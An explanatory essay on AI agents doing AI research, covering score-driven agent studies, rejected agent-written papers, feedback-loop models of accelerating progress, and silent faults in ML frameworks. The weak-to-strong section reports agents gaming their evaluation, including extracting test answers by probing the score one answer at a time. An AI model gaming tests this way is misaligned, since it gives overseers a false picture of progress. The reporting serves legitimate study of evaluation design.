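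So people had done much of the designing when they wrote the menu. The menu also limited what the search could find. On the language test, it contained only components that read text one word at a time and carry a memory forward. The Transformer doesn't work that way, so the search could not have produced it.

The score could also mislead. Training every candidate fully took a lot of compute, so later methods used tests that needed less, and these were not always reliable. Li and Talwalkar trained four designs, and the one that led after 100 passes through the data came last after 600. When Yang and colleagues changed the depth of 32 random designs, some moved by as many as 18 places in the ranking.

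For architecture search, people had to supply a fixed menu of options and a score. A coding agent doesn't need the menu, because it can write any program. Studies of agents doing research divide fairly neatly by whether the agent had a score.

### Agents with a score to improve

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. The faster program must still pass a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the size of the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting program leaves, so the comparison with a person is more informative than the figure of 52.

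That task resembles engineering more than science. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the open research problem of how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. In the main experiment, the two models had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. The weak model had half a billion weights and the strong one four billion.

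The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if trained on correct answers. A method that gets the strong model to 70% using only the weak model's answers recovers half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing methods, designing and running experiments, and posting their findings to a shared forum. They recovered 97%, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. One of their less obvious methods trained the strong model on only half the examples, favouring those that the weak model had labelled the same way as similar examples.

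The comparison flatters the agents in several ways:

- The two authors were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones.
- Fourteen person-days is about 112 working hours, a seventh of what the agents had.
- The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could fit their methods to the test.
- People gave each agent a different direction to start from. Without this help, the agents soon crowded into a few approaches and made slower progress.

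Other kinds of human guidance hurt the agents' performance. In early trials, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps did worse than agents with no set procedure, which tended to try a quick, small test before running a full experiment.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On a set of maths questions, the most common answer was often right, so the agents could ignore the weak model. Some agents worked out the correct answers to test questions by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had tried to make the tests hard to cheat on, but none of them had predicted these tricks.

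The agents' best method also worked on maths and coding questions, while another worked on maths but failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they didn't adapt the method well enough. Even so, the study is good evidence that agents can design experiments, and weaker evidence that their discoveries are useful elsewhere.

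*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports more encouraging results on that point. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten common faults out of language models, such as deceiving or flattering users. The improvements held up on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers chose this kind of problem partly because many of the faults already had public benchmarks.

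### Agents without one

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent on research where there is no number to improve. The researchers found two teams who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but had not yet made them public. The researchers gave the central question of each paper to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 of model use, and access to GPUs and the open web. The two teams then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

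The agents did all the engineering without help. They also understood the questions and proposed directions much like those the authors had taken. But the two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' main failing was misjudging what would count as an answer. They tested promising hypotheses on small datasets that they had put together by hand or generated artificially, then presented the negative results as findings, although the tests were too weak to support them. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with time to spare and more than half of their model budget unspent, although the instructions encouraged them to use it. They also exceeded the conference's length limit.

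The AI papers were held to a high standard, since the original authors had spent months on their questions and NeurIPS also rejects many papers written by people. The original authors knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a tiny sample, but Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and nearly all the same problems appeared. They plan to test newer models.

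Some AI-written papers have passed peer review. Sakana's AI Scientist submitted three to a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues consider such results weak evidence because a developer can submit many papers and publicise only the successes, and reviewing is noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

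### Choosing the next step

Most research decisions are smaller than the choice of a question, such as what to check first when a training run behaves oddly. Anthropic tested this kind of judgment using 129 moments from its researchers' Claude Code sessions where the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, decided whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, was judged to have the better idea 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview reached 64% in April 2026.

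These numbers don't show that the model has better judgment than the researchers, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they do. It picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so even a mediocre suggestion had a good chance of winning. To check whether the judge favoured Claude, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models won only about 20% of the time.

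Suppose Mythos Preview has the better idea 64% of the time when the researcher is about to go wrong and 20% of the time when she isn't. It would then have the better idea in most cases only if she were about to go wrong in more than about 68% of her decisions (0.68 × 64% + 0.32 × 20% ≈ 50%), and few researchers go wrong that often. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is more informative, because the models were tested on the same decisions. A model that often has a better idea when the researcher is about to go wrong could also provide a valuable second opinion, if she could tell when to listen to it.

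OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This figure is based on an AI classifier's ratings of the sessions and doesn't distinguish a one-line hint from a rescue.

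OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced. This is only limited evidence that agents leave planning to people, because a plan takes few words. The researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 likewise said that planning takes little time but matters a great deal. OpenAI gives better evidence when it says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

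Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks its staff gave it in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A task counted as a success if another copy of Claude judged that it was done without needing correction. In one example, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one setting after another and found the cause in about two hours, where a person would have needed two to three days. Nobody had told Claude how to approach the problem, but it was easy to tell when the problem was solved because the jobs stopped crashing.

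### Does a good score explain the difference?

| Study | What people supplied | Feedback during the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | Menu and score | Accuracy on held-out pictures | Close to the best human designs, after people enlarged the winner |
| Anthropic's speed test | Program and correctness checks | Running time | 52 times faster, against 4 for a person |
| Wen and colleagues | Problem, score and starting directions | Share of the gap recovered | 97%, against 23% for two people; no clear gain in production |
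| *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* | Ten faults and ways to measure them | Benchmark scores | Significant improvements that carried over to other tests |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Research question | Written reviews from AI tools | Two rejected papers |

In these studies, agents did well when they could measure their progress and badly when they couldn't. The contrast between the weak-to-strong agents and the ones that wrote the rejected papers is especially suggestive, because both had about the same number of days and the ones that failed were running a newer model.

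The two studies differ in other ways, though. Wen and colleagues used nine agents on one problem rather than a single agent. Their agents also had to beat a week's work by two people, while the other study's agents had to match months of work by a research team. A cleaner test would give two groups of agents the same question and budget, but give only one group a score. If both groups produced equally poor papers, the difficulty would lie in the question or the standard.

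There is also a sign that feedback alone isn't enough. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to get reviews of their drafts from other AI systems. Over dozens of rounds, the agents' own reviewing system never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviews raised many of the objections the human authors later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and carrying on.

A written review is harder to act on than a score. The weak-to-strong agents could train a model in under two hours, see whether the score had gone up and keep the change if it had. A reviewer who says the dataset is too small to settle the question may not know which dataset would, and finding one might mean discarding three days' work. An agent can therefore be good at steadily improving a score and still be poor at recognising that it should start again.

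A score is useful only if it is both quick to obtain and reliable, and these requirements often conflict. Wen and colleagues used small models to keep each experiment fast, which may be part of the reason their agents' method did so little for a production model. Architecture search had the same problem when short training runs favoured the wrong designs. The researcher with the new optimizer also got an unreliable score, because her script accidentally tested the model on easier text. She became suspicious because the result was too good. An agent told only to raise the score would have had no reason to look for the mistake.

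Like architecture search, today's agents depend on a score that somebody else has to design and defend. But architecture search was a poor guide to the range of ideas these agents can propose, since a controller choosing among 16 grid sizes could never have come up with a new way to select training examples.

The success of random search also suggests a comparison that the weak-to-strong study did not make, between its agents and a simple program that tries random combinations of known methods with the same $18,000 and unlimited scoring. The agents would probably win, but architecture search also looked clearly better than random choice until researchers gave random choice a decent budget.

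### How much of research can have a score?

Even if agents could only work on problems with a score, they would have plenty to do. For example, researchers can compare optimizers by measuring the training time needed to reach a fixed loss. Kirgis and colleagues mention a 2026 Prime Intellect project in which agents searched through NanoGPT training settings and, by the company's account, beat its human baseline. If Anthropic is right that most progress comes from small, incremental improvements, agents may be able to make much of it this way. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that AI will become very good at this kind of narrow optimization without getting much better at other work.

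Wen and colleagues question whether agents need *research taste*, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth the effort. They suggest that if taste just means picking directions that turn out well, trying many different directions might work equally well. Whether it does depends on how much each trial costs. Suppose one idea in 20 works, but one in five works among those chosen by a person with good taste. Her taste then saves 15 trials per success. At $100 per trial, that saves $1,500, and it may be easier to try everything. At $1 million per trial, it saves $15 million. Taste should therefore matter most for large experiments that can't be replaced by small ones.

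Wen and colleagues also expect that people in their field will spend less time proposing ideas and more time designing evaluations for agents to work on. People would still need judgment, because designing a good evaluation means deciding in advance what result would matter and anticipating how an agent might cheat.

People chose the research question in every study in the table. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. A laboratory could test how well such a system chooses questions by collecting 20 proposals from it and 20 from the laboratory's own researchers, funding a random half of each list, and asking experts to rate the results without knowing who proposed what. The projects would take months, so the laboratory would probably be using a better model by the time the ratings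 came in.

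## What changes when a tool improves along with the AI systems it helps to build?

Theano did not improve when people used it to train better models. A coding agent runs on a language model, so researchers who use it to build a better language model also get a better agent. Some people expect this loop to make AI progress faster and faster, although older technologies had loops too, and most of them did not keep accelerating on their own.

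### Tools that helped to build themselves

A compiler is a program that translates code into instructions a chip can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the same language it translates, so it can compile itself. Suppose they add an optimization that makes every compiled program run 10% faster. They compile the new compiler with the old one, then use this first copy to compile the same source code again. The second copy runs 10% faster than the first because it was compiled with the new optimization. A third copy comes out identical to the second. Recompiling the compiler with itself delivers the whole gain in one pass, and after that somebody has to think of another optimization.

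Chip design is a harder case because each round of improvement helps with new work. Engineers design and check new chips with software that runs on the previous generation of chips, so every generation gives them faster tools for the next. Yet Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reported from an early version of the study that research productivity in the industry was falling by about 6.8% a year. At that rate, productivity falls 18-fold in a little over 40 years, and if density doubles every two years, each doubling needs about a seventh more researchers than the one before.

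The later researchers had far better computers than the earlier ones, so these figures already include any help they got from the loop. Their productivity still fell. Density kept growing exponentially because companies kept adding people.

A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to measuring researchers' output in doublings of chip density. By its figures, chips had become 32 million times as dense, while the number of researchers needed for a doubling had grown 25-fold. Going from 32 million to 64 million would naturally take more people than going from one to two, and in absolute density each researcher was contributing over a million times more. This is a fair objection to saying that ideas got "harder" to find, but it doesn't show acceleration in the sense that matters here, which is a rising growth rate. In semiconductors, the growth rate didn't rise even with 18 times as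 many researchers.

Cunningham and colleagues argue that most technologies probably feed back on themselves in some way. If so, we learn very little from the existence of a feedback loop, and we need to know how strong it is.

### A tool that keeps getting better

In the Jones model, a tool that doubles research effort once gives the field a lead of some months but no lasting change in growth. The table compares this with a tool that raises effort by 20% in its first year, by another 20% in its second, and so on. It assumes, as before, that efficiency would triple every year without the tool and that each year's gain is proportional to that year's effort.

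| Year | Growth after a one-off doubling of effort | Efficiency reached | Growth with 20% more effort each year | Efficiency reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0× | 5 | 3.4× | 3.4 |
| 2 | 3.4× | 17 | 3.5× | 12 |
| 3 | 3.1× | 53 | 3.6× | 43 |
| 4 | 3.0× | 161 | 3.6× | 155 |
| 5 | 3.0× | 485 | 3.6× | 558 |

The improving tool looks worse for four years and then pulls ahead for good, because it raises the growth rate from 3 to 3.6 times a year. Growth then stays at 3.6 rather than accelerating, and keeping it there requires somebody to make the tool 20% better every year.

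Some of the improvement in coding agents comes from AI progress itself. The earlier tools are poor precedents mainly because they did not improve in this way. For example, a better image classifier trained with Theano did not help anyone program the next one.

### The condition for acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues use the term *self-sustaining acceleration* for AI progress that keeps getting faster with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or compute. To find out when it happens, they follow an improvement around a loop with three links. Better algorithms make a model more capable, a more capable model adds to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if

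return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

If the product is 0.5, a 1% gain in efficiency eventually leads to another 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, and the total never exceeds 2%. If the product is above 1, each gain is bigger than the last.

The return to research is the ratio from the Jones model, which Cunningham and colleagues put at 1.

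They measure capability with Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. They treat each extra point as the same proportional rise in capability. In Epoch AI's data, a 1% increase in training compute goes with about 0.065 more points, which makes the elasticity 6.5. They assume that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, since either one lets a company train as if it had more chips. Doubling efficiency therefore adds 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points.

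The remaining factor is how much research effort responds to capability. Nobody has measured this well, so Cunningham and colleagues work out how large the response would have to be for the product to exceed 1. The threshold is 1/6.5, or about 0.15, meaning that each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

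At exactly that threshold, doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, the 4.5 points double research effort, and the doubled effort eventually doubles efficiency again.

They use the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's staff reported in the Mythos Preview survey. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025, when the tools had no clear benefit for engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). At the threshold, research effort would have grown almost 12-fold over those 16 points (e^(16/6.5) = 11.7). They conclude that the loop is probably too weak to sustain acceleration.

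A feedback loop can matter a great deal even if its gains shrink with each round. At 9% per point, a doubling of efficiency would eventually lead to a further gain of 1.48 times, then 1.25, then 1.13, and so on. Together, all the rounds would turn the original doubling into nearly a fivefold gain. If the calibration is right, most of the benefit from a human discovery would eventually come from the extra research it let AI do.

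### How fragile is the calibration?

The conclusion depends on how fast algorithms are improving. The calibration uses the threefold yearly growth estimated for pretraining alone. With Anson Ho's guess of tenfold for all stages of training, and effort still tripling, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to 1/(2.1 × 6.5), or about 7% per point. The 9% estimate is then above the threshold, which reverses the conclusion. This calculation applies the same formula, but Cunningham and colleagues don't report it. If the fourfold gain is accurate, any growth in efficiency above about sevenfold a year would be enough to reverse the conclusion.

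But the fourfold gain is self-reported and probably too high. It also measures people's output, while the formula uses total research effort, which includes experiment compute. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on research should be smaller than the effect on people's tasks. If labour has an exponent of 0.4 and compute stays fixed, a fourfold gain in labour multiplies research effort by only 4^0.4, or about 1.74.

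The next table shows the strength of the whole loop under different assumptions. Anything above 1 sustains itself.

| Change over the 16 points | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency rises tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort × 4 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| Research effort × 2 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Labour × 4, compute fixed | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Labour × 2, compute fixed | 0.11 | 0.24 |

The bottom two rows are probably the most realistic, because survey answers are about people's work. If so, the loop was too weak on average between early 2025 and spring 2026, even if algorithms improved tenfold a year.

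The recent rate may be higher than the average, though. Cunningham and colleagues think the response to capability is rising, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Suppose the first 10 of the 16 points raised research effort by a factor of only 1.3, and the last 6 brought the total factor to 4. The average is still 9% per point, but the recent rate is about 19%, which is above the original threshold. The data are also slightly mismatched, because the staff were describing their work with Mythos Preview, while the 16 points run to a different model.

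Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Suppose compute for these agents made up 2% of research spending and kept growing at that pace. Weighting each input's growth by its share of spending, as Cunningham and colleagues do, total effort would grow about 3.5-fold a year instead of threefold. If efficiency still tripled each year, the return to research would fall and the threshold would rise to about 18%. Cunningham and colleagues left this out because they don't know the true share and the estimate of threefold efficiency growth dates from 2024, before agents used much compute.

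The figure of 6.5 is better measured but relies on the assumption that better algorithms and more training compute are interchangeable. The results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest they aren't, because the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme formula in which capability is compute multiplied by either efficiency or compute, whichever is smaller. If both are 100, capability is 10,000, and raising efficiency to 1,000 adds nothing until the company buys more chips. Under this formula, a loop that only improved algorithms would stall. However, researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because their supply of chips kept growing. If that supply were fixed, they might look for methods that suit smaller runs.

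In a METR note, two of the paper's nine writers call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They also can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. A laboratory could narrow the range by randomly assigning teams to models five ECI points apart. The better model should multiply research effort by about 2.2 at the threshold, compared with 1.5 at the estimated rate. That difference would be much easier to detect than a 15% effect from a one-point upgrade.

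The speed of progress alone doesn't show whether gains will grow from one round to the next. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar threshold from a model in which each gain takes time to produce a better research tool. In the simplest version, more staff and chips speed up progress without affecting whether gains grow or shrink between rounds. Progress can therefore be very fast while the loop is weak. It can also look ordinary just after the loop becomes strong enough for gains to grow, because the first rounds add little. The time needed to build a new model also limits how fast gains can grow. If each gain returns 1.2 times its size and a new generation takes six months, a small lead can't grow by more than 20% every six months, however many chips the company has.

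Burtsev also shows that laboratories can cross the threshold together when none would cross it alone. Suppose a gain of 1 at either of two laboratories leads to a further gain of 0.7 at that laboratory and 0.4 at the other. If each laboratory benefited only from its own improvements, its gains would shrink with each round. When they also benefit from each other's, a gain of 1 at both leads to a further gain of 1.1 at both, so the gains grow. Estimates based on one company's staff could leave out this effect, especially if ideas spread quickly through papers and people changing jobs.

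### Why a burst of progress may not last

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a coding agent that helped to train the models it runs on. A fast Gemini model generates many changes to a program, and a stronger model adds fewer but better ones. Automatic tests score each new version, and the agent bases further changes on the best versions. The agent found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication, which sped up one kernel (a small, heavily used piece of code for GPU-like chips) by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

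Those numbers differ because the kernel is only part of the training program. Code that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19% less time, so a 1% overall saving implies that the kernel took up roughly 5% of training time. Another 23% speedup of the same kernel would save only about 0.8%, and even cutting its original running time to zero would have saved only about 5%.

A 1% improvement in efficiency adds 0.065 ECI points. If each point increases research effort by 9%, that is about 0.6% more effort, which would eventually raise efficiency by another 0.6%. The feedback from this one improvement would be too small to notice.

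AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and it removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming AI chip, so the feedback includes chip design as well. These are Google's own figures. The time saved for experts may matter more, since Google DeepMind says that optimizing a kernel went from weeks of their work to days of automated experiments.

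Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of training much more than others, which could cause temporary growth spurts. As AI improves some parts, the parts it can't improve take up more of the total cost, so further progress matters less, as with the kernel. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. A kernel that already uses 50% of a chip's peak speed can become at most twice as fast. The loop could therefore be above the threshold during a spurt and fall below it later.

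Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain a further reason. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach all of them but picks slowly, while an agent picks quickly but only up to a certain height. If the agent can reach a share λ of the apples, the share left on the tree is

λe^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ − *r*ₐ*x*ₐ) + (1 − λ)e^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ)

where *x*ₕ and *x*ₐ are the amounts spent on people and agents, and *r*ₕ and *r*ₐ are how fast each finds apples per unit of spending. The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high ones.

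Suppose the agent can reach 40% of the apples and finds them ten times as fast per dollar, with *r*ₐ = 1 and *r*ₕ = 0.1 per $1,000. Working separately, they would pick these shares:

| Spending | Agent alone | Person alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 35% | 18% |
| $5,000 | 40% | 39% |
| $10,000 | 40% | 63% |

The agent is far ahead at first, but the person catches up at just over $5,000. The best plan is to spend about $1,800 on the agent and the rest on people. Running the agent twice as long hardly helps, so an agent that does a week of human work in one run won't do two weeks' worth in two runs. After the agent finishes, people remove the same fraction of the remaining apples per dollar as before, so the agent gives the project a one-time jump but doesn't change its later rate of progress.

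Some evidence supports this pattern. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a small training program over two days. Around 20 helped, and together they cut its training time by about 11%. They were mostly adjustments to existing settings. In the NanoGPT contest, two of the improvements credited to AI systems saved about 1.2% and 0.9% of the training time, while Muon, a new optimizer that people developed, saved 21%. When METR gave agents increasing budgets for the same contest, progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars, although this result comes from a single run.

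Cunningham and Shetty estimated that agents in March 2026 could advance a well-studied problem by the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work before getting stuck. Later AI models can presumably get further. Each new generation would then bring another jump in progress, and with frequent releases the jumps could look like smooth growth. This account also assumes that nobody creates new opportunities for improvement, which is too pessimistic about agents. After people invented the Muon optimizer, for example, an agent could start tuning its settings.

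The same model allows for self-sustaining acceleration if the apples help to build a taller agent. Each harvest has to make the next agent tall enough to reach a larger harvest. Whether it does depends on how many improvements lie just above the current agent's reach, and nobody knows that number. In this model, an agent getting stuck is weak evidence against acceleration, because every agent gets stuck until a taller one arrives.

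### Lossy or compounding?

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who works on training language models after pretraining, expects friction to keep the loop weak. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that models are becoming central to AI development but predicts progress that looks "more linear than exponential". He gives three reasons:

- Agents are good at improving one number, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty in this later stage of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, which researchers have to gain without making the model worse at other things.
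- Extra agents add less and less. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, and some people can use 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Similar models also tend to propose similar solutions.
- People still decide who gets computing resources, and those decisions involve politics. Lambert considers this a smaller problem than the others.

His experience with an earlier wave of automation makes him more sceptical. While he was a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022, many researchers were excited about AutoML, which searches automatically for good architectures and settings, but he says it never changed his job.

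The point about extra agents has the best support. The agents in the weak-to-strong study mostly tried the same few approaches until people gave them different starting points, and the apple-picking model predicts a similar result. The point about narrow research describes current agents fairly well, but it doesn't rule out acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues note that the loop needs only the abilities that help to improve algorithms. AI could improve rapidly at those and slowly at most other work.

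Lambert also overstates what acceleration requires when he says that the loop must run without losing efficiency. In Burtsev's model, a gain that would return three times its size without friction still returns 1.5 times its size when half is lost, so the loop sustains itself. Friction stops acceleration only if it makes the return smaller than the original gain. Whether progress looks linear also depends on the scale. The ECI is roughly logarithmic in compute, so steady exponential growth in efficiency would appear on it as a straight line.

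Drexler takes the opposite view in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*. He expects many separate tools, rather than a single system rewriting itself, to speed up coding, data preparation, experiment tracking and chip management, with each improvement helping several kinds of research at once. AI can also increasingly coordinate these tools, which would partly solve the problem of Lambert's researcher who can't think of 300 tasks. Cunningham and colleagues point out that better models also bring in revenue, which companies can spend on more chips and data, so the full loop could be stronger than the one in their calibration.

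Drexler doesn't estimate how strong the combined effect would be, and his argument depends on the tools eventually reaching nearly every part of research. Suppose a project consists of four equally long stages, and AI can make any stage ten times faster. Speeding up one stage makes the whole project 1.3 times as fast, two stages 1.8 times, three stages 3.1 times, and all four 10 times. The last stage adds more than the first three combined, so we should expect small gains from the early stages whether or not AI ever speeds up the last one. Frameworks and GPU libraries each sped up only one or two stages.

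## What do hidden faults in deep learning frameworks suggest about AI-written research code?

Writing code three times faster helps little if the code gives wrong results and nobody notices. Framework users have faced this risk for years, because frameworks hide work that users then stop checking. Several faults in shared machine learning code went uncorrected for about three years, and they give some idea of what to expect from code that an agent writes and nobody reads.

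### When the hidden part matters

The programmer Joel Spolsky coined the term *leaky abstraction* in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002) for a simplified interface whose hidden workings still affect the result, so that users must sometimes understand them. One of his examples is TCP, the internet software that is supposed to guarantee that a message arrives. A cut cable stops the message and an overloaded network slows it, and someone who knows only about the guarantee can't work out why.

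Spolsky applied the idea to tools that generate code. He wrote that "the abstractions save us time working, but they don't save us time learning" (quoted in Willison, 2002, *Leaky abstractions*). His follow-up, *Lord Palmerston on Programming* (Joel on Software, 2002), argues that a good programmer has to know more and more even as the tools improve.

In his 2016 essay *Yes you should understand backprop*, Andrej Karpathy made the same complaint about backpropagation, the step in which a framework computes gradients. One of his examples comes from DQN, a method for learning to play video games. The original DQN paper recommended clipping the error to between −1 and 1, so that a single large error wouldn't change the network too much. Suppose the error is 5 and the loss is half its square. The gradient then has size 5, and clipping should reduce it to 1. But a programmer who clips the error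 before squaring it gets a loss of 0.5 whether the error is 5, 6 or 60. A small change in the prediction then doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is zero and the network learns only from errors smaller than 1.

The framework works correctly here. OpenAI (2017) blamed the wording of the paper, which allows both readings and makes the wrong one seem more natural. PyTorch users ran into the same problem in the forum thread *Creating a Clipped Loss Function*.

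OpenAI also looked at ten popular reimplementations of reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error. Six had subtle bugs that their authors confirmed, and some of these programs reported scores higher than the true ones. OpenAI's own DQN code had a bad setting for converting images to greyscale, which made the fish disappear from an underwater game. The program still ran, but it played badly. These were all *silent faults*, errors that let a program run and give plausible but wrong output.

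### A penalty that isn't weight decay

In those cases, the person using the framework wrote the faulty line. Sometimes the fault is in the shared code, as it was with weight decay in the popular Adam optimizer.

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, which discourages the network from memorising its training data. Programmers often implemented it by adding a penalty to the loss, proportional to the sum of the squared weights (an L2 penalty). With the simplest optimizer, the two are equivalent. If *w* is a weight, *g* its gradient, η the step size and λ the strength of the penalty, the update is

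*w* − η(*g* + λ*w*) = (1 − ηλ)*w* − η*g*

so the weight shrinks by the fraction ηλ, as intended. But Adam divides each weight's gradient by *s*, a measure of how large that gradient has recently been. The penalty is part of the gradient, so Adam divides it too, and the shrinkage becomes ηλ/*s*. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, every weight should shrink by 0.001% per step. A weight with *s* = 0.1 shrinks ten times as fast as that, and one with *s* = 10 shrinks ten times too slowly.

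Adam appeared in 2014. In 2017, Loshchilov and Hutter pointed out the difference between weight decay and an L2 penalty in Adam, in a paper later titled *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, and proposed a corrected version called AdamW. They were trying to explain why Adam often did worse than simpler optimizers at recognising images, and they found the answer by examining the formulas, not by investigating a crash. The fault affected people who used Adam with the weight decay option in common libraries, but nobody knows how many results it changed. It could also be considered a misleading name rather than a bug, since there are legitimate reasons to use an L2 penalty. PyTorch still offers both versions.

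### Random numbers that repeat

The second fault involved NumPy, a Python library for numerical work that many researchers use alongside PyTorch. PyTorch can load data with several worker processes to keep the GPU supplied. When each worker started as a copy of the main program, it also copied the state of NumPy's random number generator, so all the workers produced the same "random" numbers. They also started from the same state on every pass through the data.

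PyTorch's release notes show a small test with four items, two workers and two passes, which should give eight different numbers. Under the old version, both workers produced 340 and then 7,512 on both passes.

Researchers use these random numbers to crop, shift or mirror training pictures. With 10,000 pictures, four workers and one random crop per picture, a researcher would get about 2,500 different crops instead of 10,000, and the same 2,500 on every pass. If the program shuffles the pictures, each picture still gets a different crop from time to time, so training loses variety but doesn't fail.

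Users had known about this for years. In an undated forum thread, *Does __getitem__ of dataloader reset random seed?*, people who noticed the repetition learned that they had to reset NumPy's generator themselves, and one reply linked to PyTorch's FAQ entry about it. One participant was upgrading from what appears to be version 0.2 to 0.3.1, so that part of the thread probably dates from about 2018.

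The problem became widely known in April 2021 through a post by Tanel Pärnamaa. He had run into the fault for a second time, so he searched public code on GitHub to see how common it was. Among the projects he analysed that used a custom dataset, several workers and NumPy's random numbers, over 95% had the fault. The figure applies only to projects with that combination, not to all PyTorch projects, because PyTorch's own random numbers worked correctly. PyTorch's official tutorial also had the fault.

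*the quest for prng*, a reply to Pärnamaa, defends the behaviour as a feature. The behaviour was documented, but the documentation did not help many people if even the official tutorial got it wrong. PyTorch 1.9, released on 15 June 2021, gives each worker its own NumPy seed by default (PyTorch, 2021).

The repair could not simply give NumPy the same seed as Python's built-in random module, because the two use the same algorithm and would have produced identical sequences. A further change, PyTorch's *[DataLoader] Add `generate_state` for NumPy seeding*, avoided this and came with a warning that other libraries have their own random number generators.

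### An average of averages

The third fault concerned gradient accumulation, which is used when a GPU doesn't have enough memory for a whole batch of text. The program splits the batch into smaller ones, adds up their gradients and updates the weights once at the end. The result should be the same as if it had processed the whole batch at once.

The loss is an average over tokens, the pieces of words that a language model predicts. The faulty code averaged the loss within each small batch and then averaged the results, which is wrong if the batches have different lengths. The forum thread *Gradient accumulation gives different results compared to full batch* uses sequences of 7 and 10 tokens. Suppose the average loss per token is 3 in the first sequence and 2 in the second. The totals are 21 and 20, so the correct average is 41/17, or about 2.41, but the faulty code would have given 2.5.

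| Tokens in each batch | Correct loss | Loss with accumulation | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 10 | 41/17 = 2.41 | 2.50 | 4% |
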